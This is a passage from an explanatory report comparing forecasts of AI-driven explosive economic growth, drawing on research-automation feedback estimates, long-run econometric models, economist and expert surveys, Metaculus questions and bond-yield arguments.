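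- The effect of efficiency on capability. Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability. Each 2.7-fold improvement adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.
- The effect of capability on research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

The product exceeds 1 if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

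Cunningham and colleagues base the actual effect on a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop appears too weak to sustain itself. Meeting the condition would have required about an elevenfold gain.

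Nine percent is probably too high. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on computing, so making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple it. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with another model's index score.

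The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The next table shows the threshold for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
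|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

A gain of 9% would be enough under the highest estimate. But that estimate dates from 2026, and research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold as companies run more AI systems on research, which would lower the return. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore plausible but very uncertain.

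The effect is also probably increasing, so an average over 16 index points could be much smaller than the effect from the latest few. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither result measures how much these changes speed up AI progress.

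A shortage of computing power could slow the loop even if AI becomes an excellent researcher. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% went to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew but computing power did not, they would have to compete for the computing power to run experiments. Some better algorithms also show their full advantage only in larger training runs. If progress depends on such algorithms, AI capability would stop improving soon after computing power stopped growing.

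Progress may also come in spurts. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and further savings must come from the other part. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that computers can check easily, such as software and mathematics. The economy as a whole might not accelerate. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

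Politics could slow the supply of computing as well. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Where the dates come from

A detailed simulation can project growth for every future year, yet its timing can still depend on an outside assumption. Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 links AI progress to investment across the economy. Ben Golub, who reviewed it, praises its realistic treatment of technology. In the model, better hardware improves only newly installed computers, while better software improves all computers at once, so hardware gains arrive more slowly. Any model that turns computing into automated work also needs a figure for how much computing each further task requires. A higher figure delays the whole growth path, and the figure can't be estimated from historical output data.

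Forecasts of when AI will automate research come from other kinds of evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based his forecasts in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) on published papers and products released by AI companies. He thinks that within a year or two an AI model could train its successor from start to finish, at least for models below the frontier, and gives a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

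The simulation by Davidson and colleagues gives a singularity six years after AI can build its successor and has automated 5% of the other sectors. Clark's 2028 forecast covers only the first condition. The simulation would give a singularity by 2034 if both conditions held by 2028, and in 2056 if they held only in 2050.

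## How do these dates compare with other forecasts of growth?

Most long-run economic forecasts do not predict explosive growth. Economists who extrapolate from the last century project that income per person will grow about 2% a year over the next one, and surveys that ask about AI give only slightly higher growth rates for total output. Forecasters on prediction websites are the main exception. Conventional forecasts give an average growth rate over several years or decades, often for income per person or for one country, while an explosion date is the year of a single event in total world output.

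### Projections from the past century

Climate economists need long-range growth forecasts because output affects both emissions and the damage they cause. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, built a statistical model for this purpose from the incomes of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They first removed ups and downs lasting less than about 15 years, such as business cycles. They then split the logarithm of each country's income per person into a global trend and the country's distance from it.

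The trend's growth rate can drift for decades, but it tends to return to a fixed average. Countries also move back towards the trend, though closing half the gap typically takes more than 200 years.

The median forecast is that world income per person will grow by an average of 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, which would multiply it more than sevenfold. The model gives a 67% probability that average annual growth will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. Total output would grow somewhat faster as long as population keeps rising.

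Müller and colleagues also tried forecasting each country using only its own record. The median forecast put South Korean incomes at more than six times American incomes after a century, which they call unreasonable. The full model avoids this because it assumes that fast-growing countries will slow down as they approach or pass the global trend.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical method. Their median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Both methods showed much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed. Growth of 2.1% a year would raise incomes 6.5-fold over the 90 years. Growth one standard deviation higher would raise them 17-fold, and growth one standard deviation lower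 would raise them 2.5-fold.

Even this wide range implies that explosive growth is unlikely. Suppose incomes grew by 2% a year for 80 years and then by 30% a year for the last ten. The average over the whole period would be 4.8% a year, more than two standard deviations above the median. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the probability of an average that high is below 1%.

### Why the two kinds of model disagree

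In the model of 113 countries, trend growth varies around an average of about 1.9% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Growth of 30% is more than 20 standard deviations above that average, so its probability under the model is practically zero. In Roodman's model, by contrast, such growth is almost certain eventually.

Much of this difference comes from the equations. Müller and colleagues let growth vary over time but not with the size of the economy, which amounts to setting B to zero. In Roodman's model, a sevenfold rise in output nearly triples the growth rate, but the same proportional rise in income has no effect on growth in theirs.

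Growth over the past century also shows little sign of a scale effect. Across the countries with data, growth in income per person averaged 1.3% a year from 1901 to 1930, 1.9% from 1931 to 1960, 2.1% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.9% after 1990. Roodman's B is well above zero because his data also cover the acceleration before 1900.

Müller and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing the forecasts with later growth. The global trend stayed well within the forecast ranges. This is useful evidence of how the method performs 20 to 40 years ahead, but it comes from only six overlapping forecasts, and world growth didn't change greatly in those decades. The test can't show how the model would perform if the causes of growth changed.

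Müller and colleagues also found that 118 years of incomes contain little information about how much trend growth can vary, so the width of their forecast range depends on the values they assumed were plausible. When they raised those values by half, the 67% range widened to between 0.7% and 3.1%. Their model is a better guide than Roodman's to the next decade or two, because growth since 2019 has stayed close to the recent average. Its tiny probability of 30% growth is much less trustworthy, because the model assumes that future changes in trend growth will be about as large as those of the past century.

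### Economists' estimates for AI

Other economists start from a conventional growth rate and add the effect of AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 such estimates. In twelve, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to yearly growth. The other two, from models of extensive automation, are 18% and 30%.

The lowest estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the American economy, that 23% of those will be profitable to automate within ten years, and that automation saves 27% of the labor cost of each one. Labor accounts for about 57% of the cost of these tasks. Multiplying the four numbers gives the gain in productivity:

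0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

That is 0.71% over a decade, or 0.07% a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same approach with newer experimental results, in which workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as workers without it and each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by another 8%. It estimates a 20% gain over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's. Part of the gap arises because the paper assumes that automation will be profitable, since running AI costs so little compared with professional wages. Dropping Acemoglu's 23% would by itself raise his estimate more than fourfold.

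Neither calculation could produce explosive growth, because both count savings on a fixed list of tasks. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek get the highest of the twelve smaller estimates partly by adding one percentage point a year for faster innovation. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year by assuming that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years.

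The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, which gives 30% growth by 2035 with its default settings. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years. In Potlogea and Ho (2025), *AI and explosive growth redux*, two of the model's developers also call its default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They treat its results as qualitative. With default settings, growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but 30% growth requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of them. With three additional obstacles, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. They conclude that people who put the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99% are probably overconfident.

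*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calls the published estimates generally conservative because they rely on historical data that mostly treat AI as another part of the information technology sector. This is a good criticism of estimates that use electricity or personal computers as a precedent, but it applies less to Acemoglu's estimate, whose main weakness is that the share of tasks AI can do profitably may not stay at 4.6%.

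### What experts expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked them to forecast American growth, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, finishes years of research in months or days, and operates robots that can help in any home or factory.

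| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall median | Median if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5% is still well above the two official long-term projections in the comparison, 1.3% and 1.6%. Karger and colleagues capped the pooled distributions at 10% growth, so their results give no probability for 30% growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' pooled answers imply about a 10% chance of growth above that cap.

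These answers show that the economists mainly doubt that AI would cause explosive growth, rather than doubting AI progress itself. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Davidson gives sufficiently advanced AI more than a one-third chance of causing 30% growth. For roughly that kind of AI, the median economist gives a 90% chance that American growth will be at most 7%.

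The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and cars did. This explains their rapid-scenario forecast of 3.3% for the years to 2029 well. It explains their forecast for the late 2040s less well, because companies would by then have had 15 to 20 years to adopt the technology. Electricity, however, took about 30 years to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an aging population.

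The economists who took part may not be typical, since Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to get 121 usable responses. When they reweighted the economists by experience and region, it made little difference.

### Forecasting websites

The closest match to the growth models' dates is Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), a question on a site where volunteers submit and update forecasts. World output would have to exceed its previous record by 30% in a single year. In October 2025, the median answer from 114 forecasters was January 2055, with a 25% chance of this happening by the end of 2035 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2123 or never.

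This median is 12 years later than Davidson's figure for Roodman's model and 38 years earlier than the one for the growth multiplier. Ajeya Cotra's older forecast is similar. According to Davidson, she put the chance of AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance of 30% growth in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024), the median forecast was 9.4% growth (AGI is artificial general intelligence). These forecasts are compatible if growth takes more than five years to speed up, or reaches 30% only briefly. Both are far above what the economists expect from rapid AI progress.

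The forecasters also seem to expect a jump. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%* (2020) was December 2052, only two years before the median for a single year of 30% growth. On Roodman's curve, growth takes about 24 years to rise from 6% to 30%. After a sudden jump, two years of 30% growth would lift the ten-year average above 6%, so the two dates would nearly coincide. But only 36 people answered the question about the average, and the gap between the two medians may partly reflect who they were.

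Small groups like this can disagree widely about the same event. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that world output won't jump 30% in any year before 2043. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 37 forecasters gave him an 84% chance of winning, implying a 16% chance of the jump. A small play-money market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, gave the jump a 45% chance, and the larger Metaculus question gave it 25% even by 2035. Forecasters also get little feedback, because the Metaculus question won't resolve until 2201 if the jump never happens. Their answers are reasonable evidence that informed people take 30% growth seriously, but weak evidence for a median of 2055.

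### What interest rates imply

Investors have more money at stake than forecasters on a website. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low long-term real rates showed markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

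The standard equation behind the argument is

r = ρ + θ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, ρ (rho) is impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%.

Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. The test therefore covers Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes this forecast among its growth scenarios.

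The yield on a long-term bond averages over many years and many possible futures. The table uses the values of ρ and θ above to show what a 30-year bond bought in 2026 should yield if investors expect consumption to grow by 2% a year but see some chance of 30% annual growth from 2043 onwards.

| Probability of 30% growth from 2043 | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
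| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 14.4% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point to the yield on a 30-year bond. If growth explodes, an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to people who are already rich, so the chance lowers the bond's price by about 10%, a loss spread over 30 years. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. This is good evidence that investors gave an explosion by 2043 less than a 50% chance. It is almost no evidence on whether they gave it a 10% chance or none, because nobody knows ρ and θ well enough to interpret such a small difference.

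Bond yields could also stay low even if investors expected explosive growth. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages fall by about 85% as machines replace workers. People who feared that would save more, which would push interest rates down. Investors who expect an AI boom may also prefer to buy shares in technology companies rather than bet against bonds. Low rates also show only what investors expect, and investors may be wrong.

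Companies' investment in AI supports a similar conclusion. In the GATE model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centers. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may have noticed flaws in the model.

### The forecasts side by side

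The first four rows give average growth rates, and the others give the date of an event.

| Method | Data or survey period | What it forecasts | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 113 countries (Müller and colleagues) | 1900–2017 | World income per person, next 100 years | 2.0% a year | 67% range: 1.1% to 3.0% |
| Expert survey and statistical method (Christensen and colleagues) | Published 2018 | World income per person, 2010–2100 | 2.1% a year | Standard deviation: 1.1 points |
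| Survey of economists (Karger and colleagues) | 2025–2026 | US output, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year | 80% range: 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Same survey, if AI progress is rapid | 2025–2026 | US output, 2045–2049 | 3.5% a year | 80% range: 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Forecasting website (Metaculus) | October 2025 | First year of 30% world growth | 2055 | 25% by 2035, 25% after 2123 or never |
| Roodman's model (Davidson's calculation) | 10,000 BCE–2019 | First year of 30% world growth | 2043 | 10% by 2034, 10% after 2065 |
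| Growth multiplier (Davidson) | Long-run output record | First year of 30% world growth | 2093 | 10% by 2036, 15% never |
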